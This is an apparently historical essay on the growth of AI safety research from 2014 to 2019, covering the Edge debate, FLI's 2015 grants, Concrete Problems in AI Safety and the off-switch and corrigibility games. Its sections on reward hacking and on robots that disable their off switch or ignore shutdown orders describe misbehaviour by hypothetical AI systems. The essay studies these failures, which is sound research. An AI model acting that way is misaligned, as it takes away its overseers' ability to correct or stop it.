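*Superintelligence* came out in September 2014. Two months later, Edge invited scientists and writers to respond to an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued that AI was a set of useful techniques surrounded by a harmful, quasi-religious mythology. He asked readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people. He wrote that it makes little difference whether teenagers or an AI system sends them out, because the drones are the danger. Society would have to find a way to stop them in either case, and he argued that worrying about the AI distracted from that.

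Some other objections addressed claims that the main advocates of safety work did not make. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the whole case relied on Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why an intelligent robot would want to overthrow its masters, since being clever is different from wanting power. The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubted that an AI would gain anything by making itself impossible to alter.

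Replying for MIRI, Muehlhauser pointed out that Pinker had in effect accepted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He answered Pinker and Kelly with the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that a machine would have reasons to take control and protect its goal even without any lust for power. He suspected that some of the critics hadn't had time to read Bostrom's book.

Russell also took part in the discussion, and in the passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, he agreed that there had been many unconvincing arguments about Moore's law and machines that become conscious and evil. He thought many contributors were responding to those and ignoring the stronger arguments from Omohundro, Bostrom and others. In his own version, a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. Such a system will often push the remaining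 variables to extreme values, including variables that people care about.

A delivery company might, for example, let a program set its vans' speed anywhere from 20 to 90 miles an hour and score it only on parcels delivered per hour. The program would set the speed to 90, because slowing down would mean fewer parcels and pedestrians' safety isn't part of its score. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

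Russell's reply also weakens Lanier's argument for controlling the drones. He pointed out that a capable system could reach billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure through the internet. Controlling the drones makes sense if people already know that drones are the problem, but taking away one dangerous device may not help much if the system can find its own ways of achieving a goal.

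The Future of Humanity Institute reprinted the end of Russell's reply, in which he called on AI researchers to change their goal to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He wanted them to treat this as part of AI, just as containment is part of fusion research. He thought regulating basic research was neither feasible nor sensible, which should have reassured colleagues who saw the subject as an attack on their work.

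Open Philanthropy had searched fairly extensively for good arguments against preparing for the risks. It considered the Edge discussion representative of what it found, and largely unconvincing. Its two main technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, already thought the subject deserved more research, so it may have been easy to persuade. Most of the discussion's 18 listed commenters were not AI researchers. The discussion is good evidence that clever people misunderstood the argument, but much weaker evidence about why computer scientists had not worked on the problem.

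### Hostility or inattention?

Karnofsky once assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and didn't bother to explain them. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he described how he gave up this view as he got to know the field.

Part of his evidence came from conversations that Open Philanthropy arranged in early 2016 with AI and machine learning researchers it didn't already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. It requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Open Philanthropy found only a couple of strong sceptics, fewer than it had expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time thinking about the risks, and those who had views generally supported its plans.

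A few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. But even if all ten of the missing people were strong sceptics, there would be only about 12 strong sceptics out of 35, or roughly a third. Some of the others may have been polite because the foundation had money to give away. That could explain why they supported its plans, but it is less likely to explain why they admitted they hadn't thought much about the subject.

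Larger surveys also found more support for safety work than the opposition to it would suggest. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted safety to have more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey from 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that 70% of 1,329 respondents to a 2023 survey wanted the same, only slightly more than the year before.

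A change in definition may explain some of the rise from 47% to 68%, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The later survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which few engineers would oppose. But the 2023 survey used both this kind of new definition and an older one, which gave research on long-term threats to human existence as an example, and the answers did not differ significantly. Spending on safety also grew throughout these years, so people who asked for more in 2023 wanted an increase on a much larger amount.

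A researcher can say in a survey that society should give safety work more priority without committing to do any, and can sincerely want more of it while expecting other people to do it. Respondents in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reported only moderate familiarity with the subject on average, which fits the impression from the 2016 conversations.

All of this evidence comes from after 2015, when the subject was much better known. For earlier years, the best evidence is the AAAI panel, whose members rejected the idea that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Their judgement was considered but not firm. In 2015 at least seven of the 25, including both chairs as well as Mitchell, Dietterich and Etzioni, signed an open letter calling for more research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy couldn't tell how many of the signatories were worried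 about losing control of AI. It thought that any who weren't worried but signed without adding reservations probably hadn't paid much attention to the question.

Inattention is therefore a better explanation than hostility for most of the field, at least by 2014. A hostile field would have been much harder for a donor to help, whereas researchers who are just busy with other work may change their plans if offered a grant and a well-defined problem.

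### What *Superintelligence* changed

Bostrom's book made the subject hard for educated people to ignore. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking praised it. In January 2015, Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, and mentioned Bostrom and superintelligence in the question. Nearly 200 people sent essays, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*.

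Bostrom's book also gave critics a single, detailed argument to respond to. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review by a computer scientist at New York University, disputed Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour would be especially difficult to build into a machine. This objection was much more useful than asking why robots would be evil, because it concerned the control problem itself. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book for the academic journal *Futures*. Open Philanthropy didn't endorse all of Bostrom's arguments, but it recommended the book as the most detailed case for a particular risk from AI.

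Some of the book's apparent influence was due to progress in AI. Russell told GiveWell in February 2014, six months before the book came out, that concern had been rising for several years as development accelerated. Selman thought his colleagues had changed their minds mainly because machine perception had started to work. The AAAI panel also had some influence. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a new long-term project at Stanford to the panel.

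Many of the old objections survived. Muehlhauser's *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015) collected answers to people who had criticised such worries since Bostrom's book came out, including the economist Alex Tabarrok and two former members of the AAAI panel, Etzioni and the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng. His replies to all three dealt with how soon advanced AI might arrive. The association with science fiction survived too. In 2019 Wilks argued that science fiction had helped motivate the book's revival of the idea.

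Karnofsky thought that efforts to draw attention to the risks had contributed to inaccurate media coverage. He worried that this could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. In 2016 he also found that few people at the organisations working on AI risk had substantial experience in mainstream AI research, so the book had not brought the two groups together.

The book also did not provide the technical framework that Russell wanted. Bostrom discussed many possible ways to control a superintelligence and found serious difficulties with nearly all of them. A machine learning researcher could finish it convinced that the problem was important and still not know what to work on. This uncertainty has continued even though the problem is no longer neglected. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure,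 still listed uncertainty about which areas were most promising as a bottleneck, along with a shortage of people with the technical skills.

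## 2015: the first open grant competition

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with money from Jaan Tallinn, who already supported MIRI. Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, attended along with many of the people who were building AI. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included DeepMind's three founders, the two researchers who wrote the leading AI textbook, and both chairs of the AAAI panel that had been sceptical in 2009 about loss of control.

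FLI kept journalists out and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission, so a computer scientist could talk about superintelligence without being quoted in the press the next day. Bostrom, Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the panel.

Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, thought the conference drew prominent people who had shown no earlier interest in AI safety and led many of them to take the subject more seriously. It wrote this while explaining why it was giving FLI more money, so it was not a neutral observer, but what happened next supports its impression.

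The participants produced a list of research priorities, which FLI published with an open letter calling for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended the conference and 8,600 signed the letter. The signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The letter was easy to sign because the priorities ranged from unemployment and driverless cars to superintelligence, and concern about any one of them was reason enough to sign.

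On 15 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which had helped organise the conference, announced that Musk, one of its advisers (CSER 2015), was giving FLI $10 million for research grants. This was nearly six times what the whole field had spent in 2014. Musk said he gave the money because leading AI researchers were saying that safety mattered. He had already praised Bostrom's book, so the letter may have affected when he gave more than whether he gave. Still, he could now point to the support of mainstream researchers, which donors to the Singularity Institute had never been able to do.

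### About 300 applications

FLI offered roughly $6 million of the gift in a first round, for projects lasting up to three years. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) excluded work meant to make AI more capable. In Vanian's *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (2015), Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants, compared capability and safety work to two jobs at a nuclear power plant, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up.

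FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education. It told applicants that a project suitable for the National Science Foundation or DARPA would generally not suit this competition. Applicants didn't need to have published on the subject.

The first round closed on 1 March and required only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the best quarter to send full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. On 1 July, FLI announced 37 winners and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this. FLI kept Musk's other $4 million for whichever areas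 turned out to be most promising.

The largest award went to a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for research on AI policy, under Bostrom. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and the institute's profiles of individual researchers give these amounts, among others:

| Recipient | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | AI policy centre | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Learning human values | $342,727 |
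| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Theory of alignment | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, FHI | Learning from imperfect human choices | $227,212 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain themselves | $200,000 |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Forecasting | $49,310 |

FLI awarded about 7% of the money requested and funded about 12% of the applicants. The first share is smaller because the 37 winners received around $190,000 on average, a little over half the average request of around $350,000.

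The applications don't show that researchers were ready to do another $93 million of work on the control problem. Applicants had to write only a few hundred words for a chance at $350,000, and the call also covered privacy, jobs and the legal liability of driverless cars. But they had at most about six weeks' notice, so some researchers who were willing to work on the problem probably never applied.

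The amount of money the strongest proposals needed is better evidence of the funding gap. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the first-round proposals as strong overall, but with significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of its reviewers had suggested. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 was enough to fund every proposal that the review panel placed in the top group, so by that measure the competition was about $1.2 million short in June 2015. The true gap was probably larger, because some good applicants had already left.

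### How the rules shaped the awards

Musk gave the money on the condition that FLI spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If all the projects started together, funding short ones would have left money unspent in later years. For example, ten one-year projects at $100,000 each would have used $1 million of the first year's money, leaving enough for three-year projects costing a total of $1 million a year. The panel could then have awarded only $4 million of its $6 million, and the other $2 million would have sat unused in the second and third years.

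Howie Lempel, the Open Philanthropy programme officer who worked on the competition, helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects, partly to get around this problem. The foundation's own grant, which had no such condition, could also pay for shorter work. But FLI still had to issue most of its three-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for professors to plan ahead and get university approval to hire people.

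FLI also capped overhead, the charge a university adds to a research budget for buildings and administration, at 15%. If a university normally adds 50% to direct costs, a $250,000 grant leaves about $167,000 for research. At 15% it leaves about $217,000. The cap left more of Musk's money for research, but some applicants didn't know whether or when to negotiate it with their universities.

The advice to finalists probably did more harm. FLI emailed them that it expected $250,000 projects to have a much higher chance of being funded than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 projects a significantly higher chance still. It urged them to do whatever they could to lower their budgets. Many winners received about $60,000 a year for three years, which was less than the cost of one graduate student, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). AI Impacts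 received one of the smallest awards. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, calculated that this award and a further $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Some applicants from leading institutions, whose proposals Open Philanthropy considered strong, withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that they didn't think such a small grant was worth a 15-page application, and that this partly explained why relatively little of the winning work involved deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. This is plausible but unproven, because Open Philanthropy never got to ask them, and the applicants who did discuss withdrawing with it stayed in.

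Small grants let FLI support more people and a wider range of ideas, which is sensible when nobody knows what will work. But $100,000 means much more to a philosopher than to a large machine-learning laboratory, so the advice favoured subjects where research was cheap. Deep learning had already produced much of the progress that made people worry about AI.

### Learning what people want

Russell's project tried to avoid writing a machine's goal by hand. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, describes its main idea, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and works out what goal would make those actions the best ones. Russell's group turned this into a two-player game in which a robot tries to achieve a person's goal without knowing what it is.

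The group proved that the best way for the person to behave in this game can differ from the best way to do the task alone. Someone who makes her usual coffee leaves the robot unsure whether she likes coffee or has run out of tea. If she first takes out the tea and puts it back, she wastes a few seconds but teaches the robot more. The group also proved that, under reasonable assumptions, the robot needs only the current probabilities it assigns to her possible goals, not a memory of everything she has done.

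They then applied the idea to the off switch. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would value its plan at 10, and a 40% chance that she would value it at −10. It can disable the switch and go ahead, or announce the plan and let her decide:

- If it goes ahead, it expects (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2.
- If it lets her decide, she stops the bad plan, and it expects (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

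The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was worth 10, it would gain nothing by asking, and even a small loss from asking would give it a reason to disable the switch.

This was progress on the shutdown problem, because the robot's deference follows from its goal and doesn't need a separate payoff for shutdown. But the incentive to defer weakens as the robot becomes more confident, and it depends on the owner's ability to recognise a bad plan. The approach also doesn't answer the objection in *Corrigibility* that a machine can be unsure what satisfies people while never doubting a badly written instruction to satisfy them.

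Evans worked on a weakness in all such methods: people often act against their own preferences. A program that assumes perfect rationality will infer from a dieter eating a doughnut that she doesn't want to diet. Evans and colleagues published algorithms that allow for people's ignorance and inconsistency, and an online textbook on the approach. These methods still need a model of human error, and if that model is wrong, the program may treat a preference as an error or vice versa.

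### Objects the machine has never seen

Dietterich's project began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories they have learned. A classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will usually assign anything new to one of the thousand. According to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, a profile that FLI later updated, the team found in the first year that one kind of classifier, as it received more data, became very confident that new kinds of object belonged to familiar categories. A neural network trained on small photographs made similar mistakes with icons from the computer game *NetHack*.

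To address this, the team scored each object for strangeness and raised an alarm when the score passed a threshold. Choosing the threshold was hard without labelled examples of strange objects. By 2018 they had a method that needed only a representative sample of unlabelled objects and an estimate of how many of them were new.

Suppose a sample of 10,000 objects contains 1,000 new ones. The team tests thresholds on familiar objects from the training data and finds one that 5% of them exceed. The 9,000 familiar objects in the sample should then produce about 450 false alarms. If 1,440 objects in the sample exceed the threshold, about 990 of them must be new, so the alarm catches about 99% of the new objects. With enough data, the team could guarantee such a rate with high probability, as long as it did not underestimate the share of new objects.

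Dietterich presented the result at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, and FLI's profile calls it the first method with a theoretical guarantee of this kind. It was one of the programme's most solid technical achievements. A driverless car could use it to decide when to slow down and ask for help. At that point, however, the team had shown it only for classification and planned to extend it to machines that act. The sample must also resemble what the machine will encounter later, which is hard to ensure if a very capable machine changes its surroundings in ways nobody has seen.

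### Robots that describe their journeys

Veloso's group had robots that carried things and guided visitors around a university building, often out of sight of their makers. The robots' decisions were all calculations about distances, maps and motor speeds. Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* that the group wrote a program that divides a robot's route into segments and describes each in a sentence. A visitor might hear how long the trip took, while an engineer could ask for every corridor and the battery level. Two papers in 2016 described the method and a way for users to ask for more or less detail in ordinary language.

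The robots could now tell people where they had been, but only partly why. The program worked in part because its developers understood the robots' maps and logs and could decide which words matched them. This was useful for the robots of the time, but it offered little help with neural networks, whose own makers can't read their internal calculations in this way.

### MIRI's share

MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) says that its $250,000 would pay for workshops and a few person-years of research over three years. In 2016 MIRI and FHI held a 22-day series of talks and workshops. Over 50 people from 25 institutions attended, including MIRI's theorists and established researchers such as Russell, Selman and Dietterich.

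The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists several of MIRI's papers among the results. The most important was on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no bettor with limited computing time can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Suppose it kept giving a 50% chance to statements of an easily recognised kind, and 90% of them turned out to be true. A bettor could exploit the mistake forever, so the prices must eventually become more accurate.

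This answered much of the question about logical uncertainty in MIRI's 2014 agenda. But its guarantees apply only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

In another paper, MIRI's Jessica Taylor proposed a machine called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, for example, the best-scoring 10% of the actions a person might take, instead of looking for the single highest-scoring action. If the person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 times, the machine does so at most once in 1,000, because at worst all the disasters fall within that 10%. The drawback is that the machine can't do much better than a very lucky person.

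Fallenstein had also planned to improve the models of machines that accept correction. In 2018, MIRI still had no satisfactory design for the shutdown button.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict

By April 2017, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that the winners had organised or taken part in. Dewey, who had helped run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, tried to judge how much of the work was valuable and wouldn't have happened without the grants. He thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed unlikely to have happened otherwise and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had not studied the projects in depth, and he was partly judging his own work.

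Eight other grants went to people in the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects without the competition. It attributed about eight of the 37 grants to its own contribution, and judged that six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

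It had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant. It named no examples, and outsiders would struggle to find them. FLI's list of publications includes a paper on estimating how many solutions a logical formula has, which matters for reliable reasoning under uncertainty. The paper fits one project's aim of giving machines more trustworthy estimates, but its authors might have written it with other funding.

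An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and he argued for including similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. DARPA also started a programme on explainable AI, but Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence that the competition had influenced it.

### Friends and applicants

In 2015 Open Philanthropy listed its reservations about the grant. It thought the research might be useless and that attention to the subject might encourage bad regulation, although on balance it expected the grant to make bad regulation less likely. FLI was asking it for money while advising it on the proposals, and so had an incentive to make them look good. Open Philanthropy thought FLI had sometimes failed to point out problems. It also blamed itself for a misunderstanding over the public announcement.

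It disclosed close ties to the applicants as well:

- Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently led MIRI, was now an analyst at GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began. MIRI submitted two proposals.
- Nate Soares, MIRI's new director, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts.
- Nick Beckstead, who took part in the foundation's decision, was a friend and former colleague of Dewey. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which submitted two proposals, and had worked at FHI, with which five applicants had connections.
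- One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser to the foundation.

These ties don't show that anyone received a grant unfairly. FLI's panel made the final decisions. Dario Amodei, who sat on the panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser, argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced but only four won grants, slightly below the success rate of about half for all finalists.

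The field was so small that it was hard to find reviewers who understood the proposals but didn't know the applicants. Bostrom's centre, Evans, MIRI, AI Impacts and the Center for Applied Rationality, including its summer programme, together received about $2.2 million, nearly a third of the total. Most of the rest went to university researchers, who had never had a grant competition on the subject before.

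## 2016 to 2019: the problem restated as machine-learning research

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described five ways a learning system can cause unintended harm and suggested experiments that machine-learning researchers could run on each. One of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants supported Paul Christiano, a researcher at Berkeley, while he helped write it.

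Google paid for much of the work through its research group Google Brain, which employed Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, an AI company then run as a nonprofit, and Christiano did a small part of his work on the paper there. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and the acknowledgements list no grant for him. In a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. He recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research the foundation would be most excited to fund.

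### An office-cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrated all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way. They could penalise it for breaking vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Penalising it for any change to the office would give it a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. The designers could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box. They could also penalise the robot for being in a position to do damage, but it might then smash the vase so that it can't smash it later.

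The robot can also score well without doing its job, which researchers call reward hacking. If it earns points when it sees no mess, it can close its eyes. If its designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Capping the reward doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, since that still earns the maximum. Designers could plant loopholes as trip wires and stop the robot if it exploits one, but a capable enough system might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

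Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system when people can recognise good work but don't have time to check all of it. An office cleaning robot, for example, should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a phone that someone has dropped. Asking about every object would take up too much of people's time, so the robot has to learn a lot from a few answers. It also has to work out when an easily observed clue, such as visible dirt, reliably indicates what people would say if they looked carefully.

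The last two problems can arise even if the goal is right. A robot that learns by trial and error should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can forbid particular disasters, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this works only if they can foresee everything that might go wrong. The other problem arises when conditions change. A robot trained in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. Learning systems often perform badly in unfamiliar conditions while still assigning high confidence to their outputs.

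For each problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested a modest place to start:

| Problem | A first experiment |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Have a system move a block through a room of vases, in a new arrangement each time, and see if it learns to avoid them without being told |
| Reward hacking | Let a system distort its own view of the world, and see if it still pursues the real goal |
| Scalable oversight | Show a system its reward in only 10% of attempts, and see if it learns almost as fast |
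| Safe exploration | Build a set of toy worlds whose traps a careful system could predict |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, and see if it knows when it is wrong about noisy or accented speech |

### Why this suited machine-learning researchers

Few of the worries were new. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom, MIRI and Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call to arms, and they found a sizable existing literature on safe exploration. They restated these worries as problems that researchers could test experimentally. A doctoral student could run the oversight experiment on a simulated pole-balancing task, measure the result, and try to improve it. Russell had told GiveWell two years earlier that the field lacked a technical framework. Their framework had no theorems and was probably looser than he had wanted, but people could start using it at once.

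It also required little of them. Amodei and colleagues wrote that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". An engineer who thought the intelligence explosion was nonsense could still want a speech recogniser that detects its own errors. A company could want one too, which weakens the public-good problem for this kind of safety work.

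The paper drew a quick response. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that some of the problems were already being added to Gym, its collection of test environments. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper on the Future of Life Institute's website as a milestone for both near-term and long-term safety. Researchers later built the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), one of them tests whether a system can reach its destination without changing its surroundings in a way it can't undo.

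Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, spent much of the following year talking to researchers. He reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) that it had been easier than expected to find common ground between what they could productively work on and what the foundation thought would matter most. This fits the view that most of the field had been inattentive to the subject rather than hostile to it.

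But this restatement left out almost all of the hardest part of the control problem. Amodei and colleagues mentioned systems that resist being shut down in a single sentence, as an interesting problem that other people were studying. They expected their five problems to become more important as systems became more capable, but a robot that steers around vases in a toy room provides little evidence about whether a much more capable machine would let people correct it. Open Philanthropy argued that even if the solutions turned out to be useless for advanced AI, working on them could build a community of people to deal with the later risks, which would be difficult without concrete technical problems. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it also means that a large number of papers would not be evidence of progress on the control problem.

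Other critics thought the five problems were too narrow even for existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of them with real cases and focuses on what this kind of technical framework leaves out.

### The off-switch game

Russell's group at Berkeley studied shutdown directly, as part of its work on robots that are unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a robot's choice between disabling its off switch and letting its owner decide whether to switch it off.

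Suppose the cleaning robot is about to throw out a box of old papers, with the same odds and payoffs as in the earlier example. Throwing them out is worth 10 if they are rubbish, which has a 60% chance, and −10 if someone needs them, which has a 40% chance. On average, throwing them out without asking is worth 2, and asking a person who never makes mistakes is worth 6. The robot can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

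Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of box it is, asking is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

The first term covers useful plans that she allows, and the second covers harmful ones that she fails to stop. If she is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better by ignoring her. If she decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 1. Her decision is valuable to the robot because it carries information about the papers. A lightning strike could also turn the robot off, but it would carry no such information, so the robot has no reason to stay exposed to it.

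As the robot becomes more confident, it should put up with fewer mistakes:

| Chance that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Ask someone who never errs | Asking is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

With these payoffs, the robot should ask only if the person is less likely to be wrong than its own plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version of the table's last row. If a robot is certain of the person's preferences, waiting for her is the best choice only if she is perfectly rational.

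The more harm a mistake would do, the more confident a robot should be before it stops deferring to a person. If throwing out papers that someone needs does 100 units of harm instead of 10, a robot that is 99% sure they are rubbish should still ask a person who is wrong up to about 9% of the time. This is encouraging because people most want to prevent the worst mistakes, but the robot has to know how bad the mistake would be.

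Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't think a machine should always defer to people. Their example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. Designers also can't make a machine safe simply by making it as uncertain as possible. A cleaning robot that treats every wrapper as possibly valuable will never finish cleaning the office. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

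The original paper on the off-switch game modelled a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed this assumption and worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. That choice depends on only five statistics. The 2017 paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop and had some support from an ARC research grant.

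A more serious limitation is that the robot in the game can learn about the person's wishes only from what she does with the switch. If it could also learn about them from the papers, it might have a reason to disable the switch, read the papers, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed this out and left it for later work.

Their funders included Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's new centre at Berkeley, to which Open Philanthropy had given a large grant. The Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley DeepDrive centre and the National Science Foundation also contributed. MIRI's earlier work on shutdown had depended mostly on private donors.

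### A sign error

A robot's uncertainty protects people only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. Suppose a programmer types a plus instead of a minus, so the cleaning robot counts the loss of needed papers as 10 rather than −10. The robot still doesn't know whether anyone needs the papers, but it now expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to ask.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a series of games around an error like this. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley group's approach. In the first game, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One time in ten, a sign error makes the machine value the bad outcome at 54. It then takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because it values both possible outcomes at 2 or more.

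The error and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. All the other cases together add at most 1.9, so people would be better off without the machine. A shutdown button doesn't help if the machine can choose whether to obey it, since the faulty machine calculates that it would lose by shutting down. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the button, people can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gains them 0.9 on average. But if the machine can find a route to its goal that avoids the button, the faulty version will take it.

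MIRI funded Carey's research, and his conclusion was close to its own view of shutdown. He argued that an off switch should not depend on a flawless description of what people value, because they need it most when everything else has failed. He wanted a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, in a machine with no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a machine within the Berkeley framework, but he didn't produce a design.

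The Berkeley group had already accepted much of this. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) came out four months before Carey's paper, and three of its four authors had worked on the off-switch game. They proved that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model of their preferences does better than one that always obeys. But they thought any real robot's model would almost certainly be wrong. In their analysis, a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, whereas one whose model includes irrelevant things obeys more. They concluded that for the time being designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

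Milli and colleagues also looked for ways a robot could detect that its model was wrong. One way was to have the robot follow orders for a trial period, then use its own judgement only if its model had predicted the orders well. Carey described a counterexample, a robot whose software records two different actions as the same one. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial, then always performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down after the trial.

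Dylan Hadfield-Menell later put similar emphasis on what a model leaves out. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that many failures, in theory and in practice, come from missing features. His example was Facebook, which measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates a related objection from MIRI with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is.

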